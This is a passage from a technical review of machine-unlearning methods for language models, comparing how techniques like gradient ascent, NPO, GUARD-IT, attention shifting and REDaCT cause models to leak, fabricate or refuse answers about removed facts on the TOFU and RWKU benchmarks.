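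Xu, Zhao and colleagues also traced the strongest connections inside the network. At a low threshold, the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO had much the same connections as the original. At a higher threshold, the original had none left, while the two unlearned models had strong connections tied to the wording of questions, such as "How does ... background ...?". They conclude that both methods make a model forget question patterns too strongly instead of forgetting the people.

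That would help explain the damage to answers about people outside the forget set. A single answer can combine garbled text with a new fabrication. One retain-set question asked which other awards the author Marco Rossi had been nominated for. The original model named the International Dante Alighieri Prize. After NPO, the model said he had been nominated at the "Venezia Beach Literary Festival", in a sentence that also contained a stray "at at".

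Unlearning also seems to block access to the removed facts without erasing them from the weights. Converting the models to a coarser 16-bit format lowered the forgetting rate by 9.7% after gradient ascent and 18.2% after NPO, and some private details reappeared.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues' method, ReLearn, trains the model to give vague but relevant answers, and it weakened the connections tied to sensitive names. The resulting model's output directs Gupta's fans to "established communication channels". This adds no new falsehood, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the model lacks the information.

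### Steering around a stored fact

GUARD-IT is a method that blocks retrieval on purpose and never changes the weights. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, use a separate text encoder to compare each question with the topics in the forget set. If the question is close enough to one of them, GUARD-IT changes the internal state h at one early layer:

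new h = (h − α × v) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − α × v‖

The vector v points toward the topic to be forgotten, after the researchers remove the part it shares with the retain set. α sets the strength. The fraction restores h to its original length, so only its direction changes, which should protect the fluency of the output.

Turani and colleagues attribute the resulting answers to how models appear to store facts, as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Desmet, born in, Brussels". If steering moves the model away from the object, Brussels, while leaving the subject and relation intact, the model still completes the sentence about Desmet's birthplace, with a plausible but wrong place.

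As examples, they asked versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters three questions about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, another of TOFU's invented authors.

| Question | Answer in TOFU | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did his parents' jobs influence him? | Father a florist, mother a game developer | Says the jobs shaped his worldview, but names neither | Father a chef, mother a florist | Father a florist, mother a game developer |
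| Has he written other books? | Yes, including "River of Jasmine" | No | Yes, "Le Jour de Rêve", an invented title | Names no title, but credits him with work in the "Paganism genre" |
| What is his writing process? | Begins with characters and setting, then lets the plot unfold | Says he is private about his habits | Personal experience, research and visits to places | Contemplation and personal experience |

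None of the nine answers is an admission of ignorance. On the parents' jobs, the smallest model gives an evasive answer, the middle one fabricates and the largest leaks. The answers to the other two questions don't follow this pattern, and the leak may have more to do with the settings than with model size. Turani and colleagues found that tuning GUARD-IT specifically for the 8B model raised its combined score for forgetting and utility on this forget set from 0.58 to 0.64.

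The triple explanation only partly fits the 3B model's answer about the parents. The answer keeps the subject and the relation, as the explanation predicts. But the object hadn't fully disappeared, because "florist" is one of the two occupations that GUARD-IT was meant to suppress, and the model only moved it to the other parent. "Chef" may not be a pure invention either. The father of another TOFU author, Jaime Vasquez, is a chef, and the model may have reused an occupation from similar sentences.

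Turani and colleagues inferred the explanation from the wording of the answers and didn't measure subject, relation or object inside the network. Three questions about one author, chosen to illustrate different kinds of answer, are also not evidence of how common each kind is.

### Familiar names

The triple account explains why the model would name another city, but not why it answers at all. Research on unmodified models offers a possible reason. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

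They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they subtracted how often it was active on unknown names from how often it was active on known ones. Some features, mostly in the middle layers, separated the two groups well across all four types of subject. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

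To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's internal state while it answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unfamiliarity feature to Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost every question. Deleting that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the familiarity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could turn a refusal into a fabrication. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented details about him when the familiarity feature was added. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

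The unfamiliarity feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads, the components that copy information from one word's position to another's, normally retrieve facts from the name's position. They attend more to familiar names. Adding the unfamiliarity feature weakened this attention even for well-known names.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model made by Anthropic. A "can't answer" response is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it. On this account, a hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress this response but the model lacks the requested fact.

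The two studies agree that recognizing a name affects whether a model answers, but they differ on how. In Gemma, adding familiarity removed few refusals, while deleting the unfamiliarity feature caused a large drop. Gemma's refusals may therefore depend more on an active signal that a name is unknown than on a default that familiarity turns off. Under either mechanism, the model answers when the name is well known.

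### From a familiar name to a guess

Together, these studies suggest how unlearning could lead a model to make up a new answer in place of the one removed. Suppose a model has learned many facts about Evelyn Desmet, and someone wants to remove only her birthplace.

1. Desmet's name activates the familiarity signal, which keeps the "can't answer" response switched off.
2. Unlearning makes "Brussels" less likely or blocks its retrieval. Nothing in the training directly makes her name less familiar, and a retain loss may even protect other facts about her.
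3. The refusal stays switched off, and the reply begins "Evelyn Desmet was born in".
4. The sentence now needs a place, and the model supplies the most likely one left.

This would explain why "I don't know" has a low probability at the start of the reply, which the training formulas take as given. If the model said "London" because the name was familiar but the birthplace was missing, then unlearning "London" removes that guess but leaves the conditions that produced it, and the next guess may be no better.

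The link to unlearning is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues established their mechanisms in ordinary models. Xu, Zhao and colleagues and Turani and colleagues examined unlearned models but didn't measure the familiarity signal. The connections that remained after gradient ascent and NPO are compatible with a surviving familiarity signal, though a strong connection isn't itself such a signal.

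A control experiment by Turani and colleagues, together with the Al-Kuwaiti examples, gives some indirect support to the idea that recalling a fact and declining to answer depend on partly separate mechanisms. The experiment kept GUARD-IT's way of detecting forget-set questions but replaced steering with an instruction to refuse. In the 1B model, this raised the forgetting score only from 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.68 for steering, because the score depends on the probability the model still assigns to the removed answer. An instruction can therefore produce refusals while leaving the fact almost as accessible as before. In the Al-Kuwaiti examples, the reverse happened, and steering mostly suppressed the facts without producing a refusal.

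Other results count against a simple version of the hypothesis. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent at first made the model claim ignorance about Isaac Newton's birth, although his name was almost certainly still familiar to it. Fabrication doesn't require familiarity either, since the unaltered Gemma 2 2B declined only some of the questions about unknown subjects. Familiarity probably affects how likely a model is to guess rather than refuse, as do other influences such as chat training.

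The amount of information removed should matter too. If the forget set covers everything the model learned about Desmet, her name may become less familiar, and the model should refuse more often than when it loses only her birthplace. TOFU's usual forget sets remove all the facts about an author, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting a single error about a famous person.

A direct test would measure the familiarity signal at the name before and after unlearning, then lower it and count how many fabrications turn into refusals. The size of the change would matter, because refusals after a large one would show that the signal can produce abstention, but not that its normal level had caused the fabrications. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player by adding features at about twice the magnitude of the model's own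 internal state. A fairer test would set the signal to its level in a retain-only model, which never learned the name.

Familiarity may also be the wrong signal to look for when only one fact is missing. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that differed, before the model began to reply, between questions it went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. Given one question of each kind, the feature would identify the one answered wrongly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model answered all of these questions anyway. If a similar signal survives unlearning, a model could name the wrong city even though its internal state already indicated a likely error.

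## Experiments on invented authors

To count how often a model replaces a removed answer with a fabrication, researchers need to know where the model's facts came from. A model's training data may include thousands of documents about a real person, and a fact that remains after unlearning could come from any of them. TOFU, short for "task of fictitious unlearning", avoids this problem by using invented authors.

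*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes TOFU as 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors, or 20 per author, all generated by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set, then make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and use the others as the retain set. They also ask the model about real authors and general facts to check whether unlearning has damaged what it knew before the fine-tuning.

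The model learns about these authors only from the fine-tuning, so a correct answer after unlearning shows that it still has some of that knowledge, apart from an occasional lucky guess, and any other specific answer is fabricated. Researchers can also produce the retain-only model with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on only the authors that should stay.

### Forget quality

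TOFU's main score for forgetting, called forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain-only model. It starts from a truth ratio for each forget-set question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer

The wrong answers follow the same template as the right one, and the probabilities are adjusted for answer length. In the earlier worked example, the model gave Brussels a probability of 0.70, London 0.12 and Paris 0.08, so its truth ratio for Desmet's birthplace is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14. Cutting Brussels to 0.01 and rescaling the rest raises the ratio to 33. Nothing in a retain-only model's training favors Brussels over other cities, so its ratio should be much closer to 1.

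The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution, then compares the two models' ratios across the whole forget set. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference, and a value near zero means the models clearly differ.

Forget quality falls when a model forgets too much as well as when it forgets too little. Cai and colleagues tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 10% of the authors in the forget set. The logarithm of its forget quality was about −21 before unlearning and −239 after gradient ascent. The second value is the lowest the test can produce with 400 questions, and it means that the truth ratios of the two models didn't overlap at all. Gradient ascent had reduced the model's utility to zero and, by this measure, left it further from the ideal than it was before unlearning.

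The calculation doesn't use the answers a model generates. A model that answers "London" with full confidence can score well if the ratio between the average probability of the listed wrong answers and the probability of "Brussels" is about the same as in the retain-only model.

### Attention shifting, step by step

Tan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested attention shifting on TOFU. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head copies from it, and the weights add up to one. Attention shifting lowers the weights on words that carry facts in four steps.

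1. **Finding the important tokens.** The general definition masks one token at a time and measures how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes. (Tan and colleagues print the two terms of the subtraction in the opposite order, which would give the most informative tokens the lowest scores.) On TOFU they used a simpler rule, in which a part-of-speech tagger picks out nouns, names and verbs. They kept the masking method for messy web text, where taggers are unreliable.

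2. **Setting a target for attention.** For each forget-set text, the method takes the original model's attention weights, multiplies those on important tokens by 1 − λ, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. The main experiments set λ to 0.99.

3. **Training toward the target.** The total loss is α × suppression loss + (1 − α) × reinforcement loss. The suppression loss measures how far the model's attention on forget-set texts is from the weakened pattern. The reinforcement loss does the same on retain-set texts, but with a target that gives important tokens slightly more weight than before.

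4. **Changing only the adapters.** The original 6.8 billion parameters stay frozen. Training adjusts about 17 million new ones in small modules attached to the attention layers.

Suppose that, just before the model outputs Desmet's birthplace, a head puts 0.80 of its weight on "author", "Evelyn", "Desmet" and "born", and 0.20 on everything else. With λ at 0.99, the combined weight on those four words falls to 0.008 before rescaling and is about 4% of the total afterwards. With λ at 0.80, it would still be 44% after rescaling.

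At the start of training, the two losses push the adapters in partly conflicting directions. Tan and colleagues measured a cosine similarity between these directions of about −0.3, which later moved toward zero. Adjusting α during training preserved neighbouring knowledge better than any fixed value they tried.

Both losses compare one set of attention weights with another, and neither specifies any words the model should say. This contradicts Spracklen and colleagues' description of the method as building refusal into the training objective, so that the model falls back on a reply such as "I'm not sure". If the model declines to answer, that is a side effect of no longer attending to the main words of the question.

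### Forgetting and general accuracy

Tan and colleagues used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that the TOFU project had already fine-tuned on all 200 authors. They drew their forget sets from 100 of the authors and used the other 100 to measure damage to similar knowledge. In the main test, the model had to forget five authors (100 questions).

They compared attention shifting with two methods they call aggressive, gradient ascent and NPO, and two they call conservative, the inverted hinge loss and ULD. They ran the first three with and without a retain loss, usually cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction error. All methods trained only adapters, and those that used retain data got equal amounts of retain and forget data. In the table, overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the removed answer's wording reappears in the same order. The next column gives the share of removed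 tokens that are no longer among the model's five most likely predictions.

| Method | Overlap with removed answers | Removed tokens outside the top five | Forget quality | General accuracy (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 98% | 0.23 | 0.32 (−0.51) |
| Gradient ascent with cross-entropy | 0.15 | 97% | 0.34 | 0.67 (−0.18) |
| NPO | 0.14 | 97% | 0.58 | 0.25 (−0.58) |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 0.16 | 93% | 0.53 | 0.55 (−0.28) |
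| Inverted hinge loss | 0.25 | 62% | 0.68 | 0.52 (−0.31) |
| Inverted hinge loss with cross-entropy | 0.52 | 45% | 0.51 | 0.78 (−0.07) |
| ULD | 0.29 | 47% | 0.89 | 0.50 (−0.33) |
| Attention shifting | 0.16 | 97% | 0.17 | 0.80 (−0.03) |

(The original model's general accuracy was 0.83, so the changes of −0.18 and −0.07, given here as printed, should be −0.16 and −0.05.)

If the dilemma holds, conservative methods should preserve utility. Yet the plain inverted hinge loss and ULD both reduced general accuracy more than gradient ascent with cross-entropy did, and they also produced less forgetting. The comparison favours gradient ascent, because only it had a cross-entropy loss to protect accuracy. Without any retain loss, gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 0.51 and the inverted hinge loss by 0.31. The inverted hinge loss also did less damage when both methods used cross-entropy. When the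 retain loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, both did badly, reducing accuracy by 0.55 and 0.49.

The ranking also changes with the number of authors the model has to forget. With ten authors instead of five, gradient ascent with cross-entropy lost 0.39, more than ULD (0.30) or the plain inverted hinge loss (0.27). With one author, it lost 0.24, between the inverted hinge loss (0.19) and ULD (0.36). In these tests, the choice of retain loss mattered more than whether a method counts as aggressive or conservative.

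Part of the inverted hinge loss's advantage also comes from weak forgetting. With cross-entropy, more than half of the removed tokens stayed among the model's top five predictions, and the method never reached the forgetting threshold that Tan and colleagues set. Tan and colleagues may have understated how well ULD can perform, because they left out the paraphrased training data and other special preparation that Ji and colleagues designed for it, so that every method would have the same data.

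Attention shifting made the model forget about as much as gradient ascent with cross-entropy did, and general accuracy fell by only 0.03. Accuracy on neighbouring authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76. General accuracy changed by +0.01 when the forget set contained one author and by −0.04 when it contained ten. The method's inventors made these measurements themselves, but general accuracy changed little across all three forget sets.

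### Testing the claim of zero hallucination

Tan and colleagues also report that attention shifting produced no leaks and no hallucinations. GPT-4 compared each answer with the original and judged whether it contained a leak or a hallucination, counting only coherent falsehoods as hallucinations. The researchers report elevated rates of leaks and hallucinations for the inverted hinge loss and ULD. They also found that adding retain losses to gradient ascent and NPO brought back some of the removed knowledge and increased hallucination.

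This judge would answer no to both questions for a string of noise, just as it would for an honest refusal. The two rates therefore don't distinguish a model that admits ignorance from one that has lost the ability to reply. The published examples, apart from the Desmet birthplace question discussed earlier, suggest that both happen.

| Question | Original answer | Gradient ascent with a retain loss | ULD | Attention shifting |
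|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evelyn Desmet's genre | Dystopian | "nobody knows the she works tire", then more of the same | Praises her "unique narrative style" | "blank." |
| Jaime Vasquez's parents | Father a chef, mother a writer | Father a counselor, then garbled text | Father a businessman, mother a housewife | "Nobody Knows." |
| Chukwu Akabueze's themes | Resilience, heritage, wisdom and transformation | "everybody", then "nobody" many times over | Says he writes about prominent people | "nobody." |

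ULD fabricates in the second row and evades the question in the other two. Gradient ascent's "counselor" may not be a pure invention, because Desmet's father is a counselor in TOFU. For attention shifting, "Nobody Knows" reads like a refusal, but "blank" and "nobody" don't. In another example, when asked whether Vasquez's birth is documented, the model began "Jaime was born on" and then produced garbled text.

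Even the answer "Nobody knows" may be less meaningful than it looks. The word "nobody" also appears in answers from gradient ascent, NPO and the inverted hinge loss. NPO produced "nobody knows the secrets better than Jaime Vasquez". The word never appears in the published examples from ULD, the only baseline that doesn't alter the model itself. This particular model seems prone to producing the word when training has disrupted its answers, and attention shifting may produce a shorter version that happens to read as an admission of ignorance. A handful of examples can't settle this, but a different model might not produce "Nobody knows" at all.

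The zero also applies only to the original wording of the questions. When Tan and colleagues rephrased the questions, perturbed them or added noise, the hallucination rates were 7%, 5% and 7%, and the overlap with the removed answers rose from 0.02 to between 0.07 and 0.11. These rates are still low, so the method mostly works when the wording changes, but "hallucination-free" in the title is too strong.

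The settings matter much more. Tan and colleagues varied λ and the share of tokens that the method suppresses:

| Share of tokens suppressed | Change in accuracy on the forget set | Change in utility | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −67.3% | −2.1% | 0.65 |
| 40% | −71.2% | −3.5% | 0.26 |
| 60% (used in the main tests) | −94.6% | −4.1% | 0.00 |
| 80% | −95.8% | −9.7% | 0.00 |

The dilemma appears here within a single method. Gentle suppression removes much of the knowledge, but the model still invents answers to most questions. Stronger suppression stops the inventions, but past a certain point, further suppression only does more damage. The trade-off is unusually favourable here, since going from 20% to 60% lowered utility by just two percentage points.

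Varying λ produced a sharper break, with the hallucination rate staying between 0.48 and 0.62 for values from 0.2 to 0.8 and dropping to zero at 0.99. Tan and colleagues explain that moderate suppression flattens the model's attention, leaving it without a clear focus, while near-total suppression deprives it of the content words it needs to construct an answer. This fits the example above, in which the content words keep 44% of the weight at λ = 0.80 and 4% at 0.99. It also fits the earlier account of fabrication, in which the model recognises the name and the type of question and fills in the missing fact. Attention shifting seems to prevent fabrication by making the question hard to read rather than by teaching the model that it doesn't know the answer.

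That would make the method's refusals fragile, and Tan and colleagues claim only a change in behaviour. They acknowledge that traces of the removed knowledge may remain in the model and that further training on the same data can bring it back. They also tested the method on web text and biomedical questions, where the model again forgot the target material with little loss of other abilities, but they give hallucination rates only for TOFU.

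### Whether a model should imitate one that guesses

ULD, which fabricated a London birthplace for Desmet, had the highest forget quality in Tan and colleagues' comparison, at 0.89. Attention shifting had one of the lowest, at 0.17. If the retain-only model is the ideal, ULD came closest to it.

At the usual p-value cutoff of 0.05, the test doesn't distinguish any of the models in the table from the retain-only model. A higher p-value isn't strong evidence of a closer match, so the ranking isn't very informative. But the disagreement about what forget quality should reward doesn't depend on these numbers.

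Attention shifting's low overlap with the removed answers and its high share of tokens outside the top five are better evidence of forgetting than its low forget quality. Tan and colleagues, who prefer a refusal to a retrained model's guess, treat the low forget quality as a good sign because they think differing from the retain-only model shows that the output has no similarity to the removed knowledge. But a model that has unlearned nothing also differs from the retain-only model, as the original Llama model's score of −21 shows.

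Cai and colleagues take the opposite position and accept false answers about forgotten authors, because the retain-only model, or the original model before fine-tuning, may also give them. In their view, the hallucination may come from the earlier fine-tuning rather than from unlearning. They regard unlearning mainly as a way to protect privacy, and consider a method successful if its output resembles the retain-only model's.

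Their own method pursues that goal by subtraction. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and record how much each parameter changes. They then subtract these changes from the model that has learned everything, after multiplying each by a weight:

weight = |forget gradient| / (|forget gradient| + |retain gradient|)

The gradient on each set measures how strongly a parameter affects the loss on that set. Weighted subtraction removes nearly the full change from parameters that matter mostly for the forget set and leaves those that matter mostly for the retain set almost as they were. In the test on the 1-billion-parameter model with 10% of the authors in the forget set, unweighted subtraction gave a log forget quality of −12.5 and a utility of 0.45. Weighted subtraction gave −1.1 and 0.54, compared with a utility of 0.59 for the retain-only model.

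One of their examples is a question from MUSE-News, a benchmark based on BBC articles, about which tour guide in Rome described the conditions there to the BBC as "nightmarish". The original model named Felicity Hinton. After weighted subtraction, one version of the model answered "50-year-old tour guide, Alessandro Russo", and another called him a 60-year-old resident of Rome. Cai and colleagues mark both answers as successes under this standard, although both attribute Hinton's words to somebody else.

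Their point about fine-tuning is plausible. Maccoby and Wang report that only about 4 of the 400 original answers in TOFU's 10% forget set say that the information isn't available. If the answers about the remaining authors are similar, a retain-only model also learns from thousands of examples to give confident, specific answers to questions about unfamiliar authors.

The direct test would be to count fabrications by the retain-only model and the unlearned model on the same questions, but Cai and colleagues don't report such a count. They measure probabilities, overlap with the original text and whether an answer is gibberish, so their results don't show how much of the fabrication was there before unlearning.

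Even if a general habit of answering explained all of it, someone who asks about Desmet and is told "London" would still be misled. But the cause affects the remedy. A model with that habit needs training in when to decline, which removing one answer at a time won't provide. Cai and colleagues seem to agree in part. They call refusal a promising direction and suggest two ways to add it to their method, either adding the parameter changes from a model trained to say "I don't know" or reducing hallucination before the subtraction.

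### Reasoning models

R-TOFU extends the benchmark to reasoning models by giving each question a chain of thought as well as an answer. Maccoby and Wang report that after standard unlearning, such a model can answer evasively while its chain of thought still contains the fact it was meant to forget.

R-TOFU's original scores, like forget quality, can put refusals at a disadvantage. They reward text for differing from the original, and a refusal often repeats the author's name and some words from the question. One question asks which award Moshe Ben-David won for his contributions to Islamic literature. With Maccoby and Wang's method, REDaCT, the model replied that it wasn't sure and didn't want to guess. With R²MU, which scrambles internal representations, the model produced over 1,500 fragments of dots and commas and no answer. The punctuation scored as better forgetting on the two similarity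 measures for the chain of thought, and the same was true for 385 of 400 questions.

Maccoby and Wang therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the answers into leaks, fabrications, refusals and collapsed text. If an answer matched several labels, it got the first that applied in the order leak, fabrication, collapse, refusal. The refusal label also covered hedged and off-topic replies. GPT-4o chose the same label as Claude for 94 of 100 sampled answers.

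The table gives their results for a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters. Each cell lists the percentages for forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. The last three columns are shares of the answers that didn't leak.

| Method | Answers without a leak | Fabrications | Refusals | Collapsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38 / 25 / 19 | 53 / 94 / 95 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 47 / 6 / 4 |
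| Gradient ascent with cross-entropy | 25 / 22 / 10 | 100 / 95 / 95 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 5 |
| Gradient ascent with Kullback–Leibler retain loss | 20 / 13 / 23 | 88 / 96 / 92 | 13 / 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Refusal training | 68 / 32 / 17 | 19 / 39 / 39 | 74 / 13 / 42 | 7 / 48 / 18 |
| R²MU | 100 / 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 / under 1 | 3 / 0 / under 1 | 95 / 100 / 99 |
| REDaCT | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

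Maccoby and Wang report that more than 92% of the non-leaking answers contained fabrications. This figure covers only the three versions of gradient ascent on the two larger forget sets, not refusal training or R²MU. When the forget set contains 1% of the authors, the rate ranges from 53% to 100% across the three versions, but each percentage is based on between 8 and 15 answers.

The figure also describes a minority of all answers. With 5% of the authors in the forget set and the Kullback–Leibler retain loss, 96% means 24 fabrications among the 25 answers that didn't leak, while the other 175 still revealed the removed fact. Across the two larger forget sets, these three methods fabricated in roughly 10% to 23% of all answers and leaked in most of the rest. So the experiment shows that the model nearly always made up another answer when gradient ascent suppressed the original, but not that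 it usually fabricated.

Maccoby and Wang applied the gradient ascent losses only to the chain of thought, trained these baselines for at most five passes through the data, and kept the last version whose utility was at least 0.6. Stronger training might have turned more of the leaks into fabrications or noise.

Their second model, based on Qwen with 7 billion parameters, shows some of both. With 10% of the authors in the forget set, gradient ascent with cross-entropy stopped about half of the answers from leaking. Of the answers that no longer leaked, 98.5% were fabrications, so about half of all its answers were new falsehoods. The version with the Kullback–Leibler retain loss stopped 81% from leaking, but only 42% of those were fabrications and 47% were collapsed text. The "more than 0.92" doesn't apply to this version, which forgot the most of the three and also produced the most collapsed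 text.

Refusal training, the only baseline trained to refuse, produced more refusals than the others but did not refuse reliably. With 10% of the authors to unlearn, it leaked the removed facts in more than four fifths of its answers, and among the rest, fabrications were nearly as common as refusals. The earlier calculation treated the reply as a single token, but a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought first, so the removed fact has many chances to appear before the answer.

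REDaCT edits the chain of thought and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence for leaks. When it flags the first one, the system discards that sentence and everything after it, inserts a short sequence of learned vectors, and has the model continue from there. Maccoby and Wang train these vectors using an objective with three terms. The first makes a refusal likely, the second makes the leaking text unlikely up to a set limit, and the third keeps sentences about retained authors reasonably likely, also up to a limit. When they removed the limit from the third term, fabrications increased because the model became more likely to continue with material about other authors than to decline. When they made that term too weak, more of the output collapsed.

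With the chosen settings, the Llama-based model refused every forget-set question, and its utility stayed within 0.016 of the original. The Qwen-based model refused 99.3% of the questions. These results are much better than any baseline's, but the vectors had been trained on the same forget-set questions, with a refusal written for each. In the final version, the model reproduced those refusals almost word for word.

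A fairer test used new questions that each drew on several removed facts. None of the model's answers leaked those facts, and it refused 93%, 98% and 100% of the questions for the three forget sets. This is good evidence that the refusals extend beyond the training questions, at least for the same authors. The classifier had learned from other questions about each of those authors, so the test doesn't cover subjects that nobody had marked for removal.

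## Experiments on real people

Researchers can't trace where a model's facts about real people came from, so they have no practical way to build the retain-only model that TOFU provides. They have to test directly whether the model retains the target facts and what else it has lost. Facts about a famous person are also tied to much else the model has learned. Removing the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, for instance, could affect its answers about the film version or about horror fiction.

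In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left celebrities and former US presidents out of their experiments because they judged that so many other facts depend on such people that removing these people from the model would damage it. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose name is short for "real-world knowledge unlearning", instead covers 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, because most models already contain knowledge about them.

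### Wrong answers about famous people

RWKU has 13,131 questions about the 200 people and 11,379 about related facts that the model should retain. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. Of the questions about the 200 people, Jin and colleagues kept only those that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters could already answer. RWKU gives researchers only each person's name, so they have the model write passages about that person and then train it to unlearn those passages.

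Jin and colleagues found that refusal training usually made the model decline to answer, while gradient ascent and NPO tended to produce wrong answers. They published a few examples:

| Forgotten person | Question | Correct answer | Gradient ascent | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Cuban | Birthplace (fill in the blank) | Pittsburgh | "Indiana" | Talks about Mark Zuckerberg | Pittsburgh |
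| Marlon Brando | Film he directed in 1961 (fill in the blank) | One-Eyed Jacks | "The Teaser" | "The Appaloosa" | One-Eyed Jacks |
| Paris Hilton | Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter | Paris Hilton | Paris Hilton | Paris Bennett, a singer | Declines |
| Mark Cuban (neighbouring fact) | What Yahoo paid for Broadcast.com | $5.7 billion | $4.4 billion | Denies that Yahoo bought it | "NOANSWER" |

NPO often replaced the target with someone with the same first name. For example, Taylor Swift became Taylor Lautner, and Warren Buffett became Warren G. Harding. This looks like the runner-up effect applied to names. Passages about Mark Cuban repeat his name many times, so training against them makes "Cuban" less likely after "Mark", and "Zuckerberg" is probably the next most likely surname. Fabrications about TOFU's fictional authors don't involve real people, but here the model can attach a false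 claim to another living person.

The refusal training column also fits the earlier prediction that this method mainly changes how a reply begins. Across the benchmark, refusal training cut the Llama model's score from 76 to 13 on direct questions, but only from 86 to 73 on fill-in-the-blank questions.

### Retain cost

In May 2026 Ye and colleagues published RWKU+, which adds new measurements to the same 200 people and questions. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with seven methods in three families:

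- **Suppression:** gradient ascent and NPO.
- **Refusal:** ordinary refusal training, and DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer.
- **Counterfactual tuning:** plain training on invented passages, DPO with an invented description as the preferred answer, and alternate preference optimization (AltPO), which trains on questions with invented alternative answers.

Any method can make a model forget by wrecking it, so Ye and colleagues measure how much other knowledge is lost for a given amount of forgetting:

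retain cost = drop in accuracy on the retain set / drop in accuracy on the forget set

On Llama, gradient ascent lowered forget-set accuracy from 0.923 to 0.468 and retain-set accuracy from 0.921 to 0.793. Retain-set accuracy therefore fell by 0.28 points for each point of forget-set accuracy removed (0.128 / 0.455). The retain set consists of RWKU's neighbouring facts, which Jin and colleagues chose because they are closely related to the targets, although Ye and colleagues call the retained knowledge "unrelated".

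A second ratio uses HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark:

hallucination cost = drop in the non-hallucination rate on HaluEval / drop in accuracy on the forget set

The table gives both costs, with the non-hallucination rate as "HaluEval rate". A negative cost means that the rate improved.

| Method | Llama: retain cost | Llama: HaluEval rate | Llama: hallucination cost | Mistral: retain cost | Mistral: HaluEval rate | Mistral: hallucination cost |
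|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.708 | – | – | 0.819 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
| Refusal training | 0.44 | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| DPO toward refusals | 0.49 | 0.918 | −0.45 | 0.58 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 1.30 | 0.382 | 1.09 | 1.60 | 0.706 | 0.77 |
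| DPO toward invented descriptions | 0.92 | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.566 | 0.49 |

(Some Llama values differ from the published ones. Ye and colleagues print hallucination costs of 1.235 for plain counterfactual tuning and 0.499 for DPO toward invented descriptions, but their formula gives 0.326 / 0.299 = 1.09 and 0.259 / 0.555 = 0.47. For DPO toward refusals, the printed drops don't match the printed accuracies. Correcting them changes its retain cost from 0.54 to 0.49 and its hallucination cost from −0.44 to −0.45. The ranking of the methods stays the same.)

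All three counterfactual methods have higher retain costs than the other four on both models. A cost above 1 means the model lost more accuracy on the facts it should keep than on those it should forget. But a method can also have a high cost because it barely lowers forget-set accuracy. On Mistral, plain counterfactual tuning lowered retain-set accuracy by 0.235, slightly less than gradient ascent did (0.241). Its retain cost is more than three times as high because it lowered forget-set accuracy by only 0.147, compared with 0.535 for gradient ascent.

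### Conflicting substitutes

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the large drop in retained ability to contradictions in the invented passages. Some are explicit, like King's two birthplaces in the earlier example, but others are implicit. For instance, if a language model invents a new father and a new grandfather for King independently, the two may not fit into one family.

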